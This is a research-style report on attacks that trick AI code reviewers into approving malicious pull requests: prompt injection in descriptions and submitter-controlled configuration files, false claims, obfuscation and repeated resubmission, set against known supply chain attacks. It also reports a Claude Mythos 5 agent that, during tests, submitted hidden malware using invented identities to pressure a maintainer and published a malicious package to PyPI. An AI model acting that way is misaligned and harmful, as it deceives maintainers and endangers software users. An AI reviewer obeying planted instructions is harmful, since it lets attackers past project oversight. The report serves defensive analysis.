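# Manipulating AI Code Reviewers into Approving Malicious Changes

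## What an AI code reviewer does and who could try to fool it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Projects review code to catch mistakes, keep the style consistent and keep out flaws that would endanger users. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that examines a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, launched one in April 2025 as part of Copilot, its AI coding product. Since September 2026, GitHub has let projects count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs. Someone who wants to slip harmful code into a program may now have to fool an AI reviewer as well as, or instead of, a human one.

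### From submission to merge

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every file and its past versions. To change the code, someone edits a separate copy (a branch), saves the edits as one or more commits, each with a short message, and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes submitted for review before they are added to the project. The diff is the exact lines that the pull request adds, removes or alters. The metadata is the title, description and commit messages that the author writes to accompany the diff.

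Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, give a small example. A program has to start another program, and the existing code hands over the arguments as a list, so that the operating system treats each one as plain data. The pull request replaces this with a call that pastes everything into one line of text for a command shell to interpret. Anyone who controls an argument can now add commands of their own. The diff is tiny, and the description presents it as routine tidying, with no word about security. What the change introduces is a vulnerability: a flaw that lets someone break a program's security, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. (A backdoor, a hidden way into a program, is always deliberate. Here a tired programmer could have written the same line.)

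Opening the pull request starts the project's automation, which on GitHub is usually GitHub Actions. A temporary machine builds the program and runs its tests. Many projects also use static analysis, which automatically checks code against fixed rules without running it. The AI reviewer often starts at the same time. People also review the change, especially the maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes into the project. A reviewer can comment, ask for changes or approve, and the author responds with further commits until the pull request meets the project's conditions. Someone then merges it into the main version, and users get the change in the next release.

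The tests in the example would probably all pass, because the new call does the same thing as the old one when given ordinary arguments. Catching the flaw then depends on static analysis or on a reviewer who sees from the diff what the change allows.

### Two forms of AI reviewer

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways projects deploy these reviewers. One is to run a general coding agent, a language model that can search files and run commands, inside the project's own automation. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is the most popular of these agents by GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks. In June 2026 the component that runs it in GitHub Actions had 8,100 stars, against 2,000 for Google's equivalent and 1,000 for OpenAI's. The project's maintainers write the agent's instructions. For example, the maintainers of Strapi,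 a popular system for managing website content, tell the agent to check code quality and security, and use a separate setting to list the tools it may use, including those for posting comments.

The other form is a specialised review service such as CodeRabbit or Greptile. A project installs it as an app and adjusts it through a web page and a settings file, but the vendor does not disclose its internal workings. Copilot is similar in that GitHub chooses the models and does not let customers switch them. With a coding agent, maintainers can inspect and tighten the instructions, but in an open-source project attackers can read them too.

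Both kinds of reviewer read the diff and the metadata, and most read much more. The agents that Alexopoulos and colleagues describe search the project's other files, its history and the web. CodeRabbit runs text searches over the code to test its conclusions. GitHub says Copilot analyses the entire repository and can fetch material from issue trackers, documentation and other connected systems. This context helps because a change that looks harmless alone may break an assumption made in another file.

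Reviewers differ more in whether they can run the code. In the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, a researcher allowed Claude Code to read files, consult the project history and search the web, but refused every request to execute code. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let their reviewers run code in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. The two studies therefore tested reviewers of different strength, even where the product has the same name.

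Copilot skips some file types, including the files that list which outside packages a program uses, so its approval doesn't cover them and someone else has to check them. It also takes the project's written review guidance from the submitter's branch rather than from the main version. GitHub explains that this lets people test new guidance before merging it, but it also lets submitters change the guidance used to review their own code. Maintainers therefore have good reason to require human approval for any pull request that changes the guidance files.

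The review usually arrives in under 30 seconds. It consists of an overview and comments on particular lines, each labelled high, medium or low severity and often accompanied by a suggested fix. Gong and colleagues break such feedback into a verdict, a location and an explanation, all of which help an honest author repair the code. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of reviews. A lack of comments means only that the model found nothing to flag, though GitHub presents it as a virtue, and it may be one for busy programmers.

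### How much the verdict counts

A mistaken approval does more or less damage depending on what the project lets the verdict do. There are roughly four levels.

| Authority | What the AI reviewer's verdict does | What a mistaken approval leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory comment | Informs the people who decide | A maintainer may look less closely |
| Required check | Holds up the merge until the check passes | One barrier falls, and any human approval that the project requires is still missing |
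| Approval that counts | Supplies one of the approvals that the merge rule demands | If the rule demands only one, no person has to approve |
| Automatic merge | Completes the conditions, after which software merges the change | Harmful code can enter the project without anyone looking at it |

The step from the second level to the third is larger than it looks, because a required check can only block a change, while an approval that counts can replace a person's approval.

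GitHub made that step possible on 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview that stays off until an administrator turns it on. Enterprise account owners can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can enable it for all, some or none of its repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If the author pushes new commits after the approval, GitHub cancels it, as it would a human reviewer's approval, so nobody can get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a different one.

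With the feature on, Copilot's approval satisfies the merge rule just as a teammate's does. A repository that requires one approval then needs no human approval, unless another rule, such as the one in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), requires a named team to approve changes to sensitive files. GitHub can also automatically merge pull requests that meet their conditions, and a project that turns on both features has reached the fourth level. This is somewhat at odds with GitHub's own advice, since GitHub still tells users in its documentation to validate Copilot's feedback carefully and supplement it with a human review.

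Even in projects that leave approvals off, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment does not count towards approval, but a maintainer with forty pull requests waiting will see it before reading the code.

### How common AI review is

Most of the adoption figures come from companies that sell the product. GitHub said in March 2026 that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. PullFlow, which also sells code-review software, put AI review at one in seven pull requests in late 2025, a figure that Alexopoulos and colleagues cite. Neowin's *Microsoft is using AI copilot internally for code reviews* relays a 2025 statement from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, that its in-house assistant is used on over 600,000 of its own programmers'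 pull requests a month, almost 90% of the total. These figures need not conflict, because GitHub counts reviews, PullFlow counts pull requests, and Microsoft is describing its own use of a tool it built.

They are weak evidence of reliance, because a pull request can receive an AI review that nobody requested and nobody reads. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) separates people who engage with the reviews from people whose pull requests merely receive them. Default settings can also inflate the totals. For a few weeks in July and August 2026, any project that enabled a different product, GitHub Code Quality, also got automatic Copilot reviews, until users objected and GitHub (2026) switched them off. The number of repositories that allow Copilot's approval to count would matter most for security, but GitHub's three-month-old announcement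 of the feature doesn't forecast it.

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports GitHub's count that AI agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures measure authorship, not review, but they explain the demand for automated reviewers. GitHub (2026) announced that since August Copilot can automatically review pull requests written by bots, so both the author and the reviewer of a pull request can now be machines.

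Human review has declined somewhat, but unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects, from early 2024 to mid-2026. Throughout that period, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. The main drop is among accounts that use automation to submit in bulk, where the rate falls below 30%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests the opposite trend. Among public repositories that receive agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Both studies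 are observational, and neither covers private company code.

### Who the attacker is

Attackers start with different levels of access. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open a pull request. This outside contributor controls the diff, the metadata, the comments inside the code, and whether to try again after a rejection. They cannot merge the change, and they may not be able to run some of the automation, because GitHub can hold it until a maintainer approves. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this is because automated jobs may have access to secrets and to permissions over the repository. GitHub applies the same precaution to its own coding agent, but since March 2026 administrators have been able to waive it for that agent.

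A trusted contributor has a record of accepted work and may have the right to approve other people's pull requests. Their diffs and metadata are the same kind as anyone else's, but people read them with more goodwill. In the best-known case, a maintainer of the compression program XZ Utils patiently earned that position and then planted a backdoor. Melo and colleagues assume this sort of attacker, one who has obtained contributor access, but limit them to what the pull request page allows.

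The third possibility is a stolen account. The attacker gains the account's reputation and permissions, so the danger depends on whose account it was. An attacker with an administrator's login could change the merge rules, including the one on Copilot's approvals, and would have little need to fool a reviewer. With an ordinary contributor's login, the attacker would still have to get changes through review. AI review therefore matters most against attackers who can propose changes but cannot merge them alone.

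An attacker may want an AI reviewer to approve code it should reject while otherwise working normally, or may want to hijack the reviewer and control its tools, for instance to make it reveal a password that the automation holds. Gong and colleagues distinguish these two goals in their survey of earlier work, and the defences against them differ too. Taking tools and secrets away from a reviewer limits what a hijacker can do with it, but doesn't correct a bad judgement about a diff. A hijacked reviewer can also do damage during the review, while a wrong approval does no harm until the code is merged and in use. Wrong approvals are the concern here, and hijacking is covered only where the same weakness produces both.

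Attackers have four main routes to a wrong approval:

- **Hidden instructions.** The attacker puts text in the material under review, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The general name for this is prompt injection.
- **False claims.** The attacker gives no instructions but describes the change as safe, necessary or already tested, in the metadata or in code comments. Presenting an unchanged diff in a way that alters the reviewer's judgement is called framing.
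- **Hard-to-read code.** Here the deception lies in the program itself. Obfuscation means writing code so that what it does is hard to see, while it still does it.
- **Repeated attempts.** An adaptive attacker changes the submission in response to the reviewer's verdicts or comments, and can combine this with any of the other routes.

Products differ in how exposed they are to each route. Copilot, for example, does not see replies to its comments, so an author cannot argue with it there. The reviewers in Gong and colleagues' experiments read the whole public review history, including replies.

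### What counts as a successful attack

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that meet the study's definition of success. These definitions vary so much that rates from different studies may not be comparable.

All three studies introduced above start with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The researchers find the change that fixed it and build a pull request that undoes the fix, so they know for certain that the code is dangerous. Alexopoulos and colleagues argue that this setup favours the defender, because the reviewer can find the old fix in the project's history. Melo and colleagues removed that advantage by collapsing the history before the test.

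By the simplest definition, an attack succeeds if the reviewer approves the malicious change. Melo and colleagues ask each reviewer to approve or reject, and run it once per pull request. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, two researchers with security experience separately label each written review as approve, unclear or reject, and the team uses the stricter label when they disagree. The team also repeats every approved review five times, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same submission.

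A reviewer can miss a vulnerability and still reject the pull request for clumsy style, or notice the vulnerability and approve anyway because the submitter's explanation sounds convincing. Melo and colleagues therefore report both how often the reviewer rejects and how often it does so for a security reason that identifies the actual exploit. For one class of memory error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, the second rate was only 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models they tested. A rejection on other grounds blocks that submission but gives little assurance that the reviewer would reject the same flaw in better-styled code.

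A model can have a low miss rate simply because it flags nearly everything. In a preliminary experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues showed six models single files, some vulnerable and some already repaired, and asked only whether a vulnerability was present. With neutral wording, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files but also 88% of the repaired ones. Some of the flags on repaired files were justified, because those files contained other bugs. The researchers also read the reasons the models gave for their correct flags. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the wrong problem in 46% of these cases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, did so in 71%.

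The strictest definition of a successful attack requires that the approved code still be exploitable. This requirement becomes necessary when the attacker may change the code between rounds, because the revisions can end up fixing the vulnerability, in which case the approval is correct and the attack has failed. Gong and colleagues check for this with a proof-of-concept exploit, a small test that shows a vulnerability can be used. After each approval, they run the exploit against the exact version the reviewer accepted. They may adapt the exploit to the revised code, but it must still demonstrate the original security problem, and it must fail against the developers' historical fix. They count any approval they cannot confirm this way as a failure for the attacker, which makes their success rates conservative. The method is also laborious. They drew almost all their cases from a database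 of 11,873 CVEs and finished with 159 that had a working exploit and code they could build and run.

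## What known supply chain attacks show about code review

The risk from an AI reviewer that can be fooled depends on how much attackers need a reviewer's approval. In a supply chain attack, the attacker alters a program or one of its components, and victims install the altered version themselves because they trust where it comes from. Reviewing the source code can stop this, but someone still has to compile the program, package it and upload it for users afterward. An attacker who controls one of those later steps doesn't need a reviewer's approval.

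Some documented attacks deceived reviewers. Others skipped review because the attacker had or stole enough authority to bypass it. In others, review was irrelevant because the harmful code never appeared in the source that people read. Few attacks relied on deception alone. Even XZ Utils, which people often cite as the main example of code review failing, involved all three.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone, as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless patch adding a settings file for text editors. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) used 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages to reconstruct what followed. Over the next two years and five months, Tan made only eight malicious commits,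 all in 2024. Most of Tan's other contributions were documentation and translation, which built a steady record of useful work and attracted little scrutiny. Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes emails in which other accounts pressured Collin to bring in a new maintainer. Starting in April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" complained that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already merged four of them. Kumar later wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer, and "Dennis Ens" joined in the complaints. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things limited what he could do. Ens told him to know his limits and hand the project over. By the end of June, Collin was telling the mailing list that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Many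 of these email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, and the *Timeline* concludes that they were probably fakes. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts.

By the end of 2022 Tan could commit directly to the repository. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source industry body, treats the case as one of a malicious maintainer. The most important deception was therefore winning Collin's trust, which Tan did before the backdoor existed. After that, Tan didn't need to convince him that the code was safe.

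Tan still took care to hide it. A compression library needs many odd and damaged compressed files for its tests, and people can't read such files as they read source code. The project's own notes had explained, long before Tan arrived, that many of them had been made by hand and had no better source than themselves. Tan hid the backdoor's code in files of this kind. The script that activated it was not in the repository at all. It was only in the release package, which Tan built and uploaded, and since release packages normally contain some extra generated files, the difference drew no attention. Someone who had read every line in the repository would have found some opaque test data and nothing that used it. (The two accounts disagree on when the attack began. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, the *Timeline* to 23 February. Both put the release on 24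 February.)

Two other changes are closer to examples of a reviewer being deceived, because Collin seems to have handled them himself. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen sent patches that made the library slightly faster. Collin reworked them, and they were merged. The backdoor later depended on the mechanism they introduced, and Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the backdoored release. Nobody has established whether the patches were part of the plan, and they were a reasonable improvement on their own. In February 2024 a commit containing a small typo silently disabled a security feature in the compression tool. The records list Collin as the person who committed it. The *Timeline* says he probably missed the error, though someone may have forged the entry.

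An automated tool correctly detected a problem caused by the backdoor, but a plausible explanation was enough to neutralise the warning. In early March, Valgrind, a program that looks for memory errors, began reporting problems at the point where the backdoor started up. Tan committed a supposed fix that misled people. A day later, Tan replaced the hidden files with versions that no longer triggered the warnings, and explained the change as a way to make the files easier to reproduce.

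Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor on 28 March 2024 because logins to his machine over SSH, the standard way to control a computer remotely, were using too much processor time. Przymus and Durieux say the discovery was lucky. The backdoor would have let anyone with the matching key run commands on affected machines without logging in. It had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. After the discovery, Collin had to re-examine almost three years of Tan's contributions.

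### The "hypocrite commits"

The University of Minnesota case is the closest to a controlled test of human reviewers on a live project. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers there, used invented identities to send Linux kernel developers a handful of small patches that each appeared to fix a minor bug. The researchers intended the flawed ones to supply the missing conditions for a more serious vulnerability already partly present in the code. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), reported that the approach was practical. They said they had warned the maintainers before anyone could merge a flawed patch.

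The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of elected kernel developers, reported on its investigation in May 2021. It said that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and that the one patch they accepted was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. Alexopoulos and colleagues nevertheless write that the patches partly bypassed kernel review. Part of the disagreement may be over whether acceptance requires a merge or only a favourable reply on a mailing list. Either way, a sample of a few patches is too small to estimate how often such patches pass review.

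The board also reported that kernel developers had gone back over 435 earlier commits from the university, nearly all of them sent in good faith. Most were correct, but 39 still needed repair and later changes had already repaired another 25, together about one in seven. Reviewers had stopped the deliberate flaws but let a fair number of honest ones through. Since an honest flaw and a planted one can be the same line of code, the flaws they missed may be better evidence of what an attacker could get past review than the ones they caught.

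The ethics dispute was fiercer than the technical one. The researchers had experimented on volunteers without asking them and had taken up their time. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on human subjects, and the researchers argued that they were studying a process rather than the people in it. Many kernel developers rejected that distinction because the process consists of people reading email. In April 2021, another member of the group sent patches that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took for another experiment. He stopped accepting contributions from the whole university. The group said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

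Later researchers have worked on private copies of projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues kept their experiments away from live projects and shared their findings with some of the maintainers and with CodeRabbit. But such studies measure the AI reviewer alone, without the maintainer who might have disagreed with its verdict.

### Attacks that needed no approval

The attackers of SolarWinds, which sells network management software, targeted the machine that built its products from source code. The security company CrowdStrike found in a January 2021 analysis that malware there waited for a build of the Orion product, swapped in an altered source file, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then digitally signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it during 2020. FireEye, another security company and one of the victims, discovered the backdoor that December. The repository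 was clean throughout, so even a perfect reviewer would have been right to approve everything in it. Building the same source on a second, independent machine and comparing the results could have exposed the attack.

The event-stream attack of 2018 began when Dominic Tarr handed the small JavaScript package, which he had written years earlier and no longer used, to a volunteer who offered to look after it. The new maintainer did some ordinary work and then made event-stream depend on another package, which contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of one particular wallet. The malicious code was in the published copy of that second package but not in its readable source on GitHub. A programmer discovered it about two months later while investigating an unexplained warning about an outdated function. The attack was smaller and faster than the XZ attack but followed a similar pattern.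 In both, an overworked or uninterested owner accepted help from a stranger, the published package differed from the source, and an odd side effect led to the discovery.

Attackers can get publishing access faster by stealing a login than by earning one. On npm, the registry JavaScript programmers use to share packages, anyone with a package's publishing credentials can upload a new version directly, without a pull request or diff. In September 2025, a fake email from npm tricked Josh Junon, who maintained several very popular packages, into giving up his login. The attackers published infected versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Days later, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud began searching infected machines for credentials and using them to infect any packages the victims could publish. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than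 500 infected packages.

In the main cases of early 2026, attackers used hijacked accounts or stolen credentials. In March, they took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to fetch data from the web. The same month, attackers with stolen credentials tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their automation. Soon afterwards, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models, appeared on PyPI, the Python package registry. LiteLLM's developers traced the theft of their publishing credentials to Trivy.

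Code review becomes relevant again downstream, because a project that uses axios will eventually get a pull request raising the version number, often from a bot. The diff is one or two lines and does not contain the malicious code. Copilot skips package lists, so it would not examine even those lines. Scanners that inspect the packages themselves have a better chance of finding the code, although some attackers now include text aimed at AI scanners.

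### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an outsider added malicious instructions to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The instructions, to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, were in the version that runs inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. Some press accounts said that Amazon's staff had accepted a malicious pull request, which would make the attack a failure of review.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives a different account in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). According to AWS, the attacker obtained an access token, a kind of password for software, that had more permissions than it should have had, and used it to commit the code directly. The code then went into release 1.84.0 automatically. A syntax error stopped it from running, and AWS withdrew the release. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that its build service automatically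 ran code from pull requests, including those from strangers, and that such code could read the token from the build machine's memory.

The pull request therefore attacked the automation, and the attack succeeded before any approval. The isolation of untrusted code and the limits on the token both failed. AWS now advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically and to remove write permission from tokens wherever they can. Anything in the repository also went out in the next release without a further check, and only the attacker's own mistake compensated for the missing check. In August 2025, attackers used a similar route against Nx, a tool for building JavaScript programs. A flaw in how the automation handled pull requests gave them a publishing token.

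Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that the pull requests used to extract the Amazon token had not come to light, and asked who had interacted with them. A person or tool may have looked at one and seen nothing wrong. Based on the published evidence, a review would have made no difference, because the build did not depend on anyone's approval.

### Claude Mythos 5

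One attempt in 2026 did depend on getting a pull request approved. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. During the test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted hidden malware to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public tested the code and warned the maintainer, who closed the pull request. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute noticed the activity when its monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network, and that it found no resulting real-world harm.

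*UK Cyber Test* (Gooding) reports that in a separate test run by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI without review, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI removed it. By contrast, the attempt that had to get past a reviewer failed, though two incidents prove little.

### How much review there is to get past

All this assumes that someone reviews the changes. No identifiable primary study supports the reported figure that 73% of merged pull requests in 300 active repositories had no substantive review. Without one, readers can't tell which repositories the figure covers or what "substantive" means, so it should not count as evidence.

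How often pull requests are merged without review varies widely with the kind of pull request. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of 19,263 merged open-source pull requests written with AI help received no review or comment from anyone but their author, compared with just under 20% of 140,042 written without it. Among AI-assisted pull requests from contributors who owned none of the existing code, the share was 87%. Those contributors aren't necessarily strangers to the project, but they are the group that an outside attacker would most resemble.

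*On Autopilot?* found a wide gap between AI-assisted and other work, but the corresponding gap in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* counts every pull request equally, so a few prolific people could account for much of the difference. The two studies also chose different repositories and may have identified AI help differently, and one sample may contain many more people merging their own work into small projects. Any single number for AI-assisted code therefore mostly reflects the choice of sample.

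A recorded approval may have followed only a glance at the change. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories. In repositories run by teams, one in three pull requests was merged without approval. Of the approvals given, 62% contained no text, and 509 came faster than a person could have read the diff. Reviewsaur sells a product that quizzes reviewers on what they have approved, so it has a commercial interest in finding that reviews are poor. An approval without text can also follow a careful reading. The 509 fast approvals are harder to explain that way, but they are a very small part of the total.

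People skip review for some types of agent-written change more than others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* looked at projects that merge some changes unreviewed. Among agent-written changes, these projects merged 69% of test changes without review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganise code and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. Spending less time on tests is sensible because they don't usually reach users, but Tan hid the XZ backdoor in test files because nobody would look at them closely.

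These figures matter for judging how much harm an AI reviewer's mistake can do. An AI approval can make an attack easier if it replaces a careful person who used to read every change. But if nobody was reading the changes, even a reviewer that misses half the attacks is an improvement, as long as the maintainers don't relax other checks because of its approval.

### What an AI reviewer could have seen

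The rest of this section is inference, because nobody is known to have run an AI reviewer on these changes before they did their damage. Testing current models on the older cases would prove little, since their training data includes accounts of those attacks. We can still examine what signs of an attack, if any, a reviewer could have seen.

| Case | Was the harmful part in a diff before release? | What an AI reviewer could have seen (inference) |
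|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Partly | The typing error and some unexplained binary files, but not the script in the release package |
| Hypocrite commits | Yes | The flaw, if it read enough of the surrounding code |
| SolarWinds | No | Nothing |
| event-stream | Only the new dependency | An unfamiliar package with little history |
| npm credential thefts | No | Nothing in the original project, and a changed version number in projects that use the package |
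| Amazon Q | Unknown for the pull request that exposed the token; the later commit bypassed review | Perhaps suspicious code in the pull request, but too late to stop the build |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Malware accompanying a genuine bug fix |

An AI reviewer would probably have done best on the typing error in XZ. The error stopped a small test program from compiling, so the project's setup script treated the security feature as unavailable. A tired person can easily overlook a stray character, but a model that reads every line equally closely, or can run the code, has a good chance of noticing it. A warning about that commit might have led someone to look at Tan's other work, or Tan might simply have fixed the error and continued.

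The rest of the XZ attack would have been much harder to catch in review. The speed improvement was defensible, the test files looked like the others, and the harm came from how the pieces worked together. Researchers have since tested this difficulty by spreading a change over several pull requests. The last piece was outside the repository, so a reviewer would have had to compare the release package with the source to find it. That check is useful, but it is not part of reviewing a pull request.

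Tan's position as a maintainer would have been a further obstacle for an AI reviewer. In 2023 Tan changed the settings of a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs for crashes, so that its bug reports went to Tan. Tan later switched off the feature the backdoor would depend on, but only for those tests. That second change may have had an innocent reason, but a maintainer who can adjust one automated check can probably adjust an AI reviewer too, by rewriting its instructions or excluding the test files to save time. An AI reviewer protects a project from its own maintainers only if no single maintainer can reconfigure it.

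The Mythos 5 incident is the only one of these cases in which an AI model is known to have helped evaluate the code during the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* names Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, as the person who gave the warning. The agent's two accounts argued with him so confidently that he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. This is one favourable anecdote, and Demir already suspected the code when he asked Claude. An AI reviewer with no prior suspicion has a harder task when the same pull request includes a working bug fix and an apparently independent user vouches for it. The reviewer may also face this task repeatedly, since The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*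 (2026) reports that the agent went through three versions of its hidden code, replacing each after someone flagged it.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known attack in which an AI reviewer's approval was the decisive failure. Few such attacks are likely to have become public yet, because GitHub has let Copilot's approval count towards a merge for only three months, and the XZ backdoor came to light more than two years after Tan's first patch. Attackers also still have easier options, such as stealing a publishing credential, that don't require fooling any reviewer.

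## Hidden instructions to the reviewer

Whoever writes a pull request also writes much of what the AI reviewer reads. They can use that text to give the reviewer instructions, which is called prompt injection. The simplest injection is a one-line instruction to approve the change.

A submitter can use an injection to direct what the model does, or a false claim to mislead it about the code. A reviewer can check claims about the code against the diff. Instructions can't be checked this way because they aren't true or false, and a reviewer should usually disregard any that come from the submitter, however sensible they sound.

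Some text both makes a claim about the code and instructs the reviewer. For example, a code comment might say that a function is safe and ask the reviewer not to warn about it. The request makes the comment an injection, even if it is worded politely. If the reviewer then gives no warning, the model may have followed the request, or it may have accepted the claim and found nothing to warn about. A researcher would have to test the claim and the request separately to tell which happened. A statement that a file needs no security review is harder to classify, because it is worded as a claim but meant as an order. One workable test is to ask what the model has to accept for the text to succeed. The text is an injection if the model has to accept the writer's authority over the review, and a claim if it only has to accept a fact about the code.

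Published work often uses the term "prompt injection" more loosely. Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, describes its large experiment as a test of prompt injection (Cloudflare, 2026). The sample text it prints is addressed to AI reviewers by name but only offers assurances about the code, so by the stricter definition the experiment mostly measured the effect of false claims.

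### Why the weakness exists

An employee can tell a manager's instructions from a sentence in a file partly because the two arrive separately, but a language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. The software around the model, called the harness, builds this sequence from the vendor's instructions, the project's review guidance, the metadata, the diff and perhaps other files. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) traces the weakness to this single stream, in which the model can't reliably separate its instructions from its data. The harness can label each part, but the labels are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

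JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* compares the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent way to separate them. A reviewer therefore has to understand sentences that sound like orders without obeying them. It can't skip them all, because code contains many legitimate ones, such as a comment warning other programmers not to reorder two lines.

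People and models may also see different versions of the same pull request. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in a pull request's description, but an agent that receives the raw text reads them. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for hidden text. They found 2,281 items with text meant for AI agents, of which only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the items came from projects coordinating their own agents. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, and about 40% of those adjusted a team's own AI reviewer, for instance by asking for reviews in Japanese. A reviewer that ignored every instruction inside a pull request would therefore also ignore legitimate instructions that teams use.

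### Ranking the sources of instructions

AI developers have responded by training models to rank their sources of instructions. Researchers at OpenAI called this an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's requests, then text from files, web pages and tools. Training presents the model with conflicts between sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. A reviewer trained this way should treat an instruction in a diff as material to review.

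Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *GitInject* that models now make this distinction. They ran real GitHub Actions workflows in temporary repositories of their own, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They put similar instructions either in the description of a pull request or issue, or in a configuration file, which holds a project's standing instructions and which the agent loads before it starts work. The workflows loaded the submitter's version of that file, so the attacker's text had the same rank as the project's own rules.

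Six of the nine models in the main comparison resisted every instruction in a description, but seven obeyed both instructions they received through a configuration file. These counts include attempts to distort the review and attempts to steal credentials, but not an attack that only ran up the owner's bill.

One attack targeted only the reviewer's judgement. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and its configuration file contained an instruction to leave that type of code out of the review, justified by a claim that other people checked it. Claude followed the instruction and reported only unrelated problems. When the researchers removed the file, Claude flagged the flaw.

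The exact wording seems to have mattered little. Isbarov and colleagues had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase succeeded in the configuration file and failed in the description. In a sense the ranking worked as intended, but the harness gave a stranger's text the wrong rank. Training a model to follow the ranking more strictly would not fix that, and might even make it more likely to obey the planted file. Isbarov and colleagues did not test Copilot, which also takes its review guidance from the submitter's branch.

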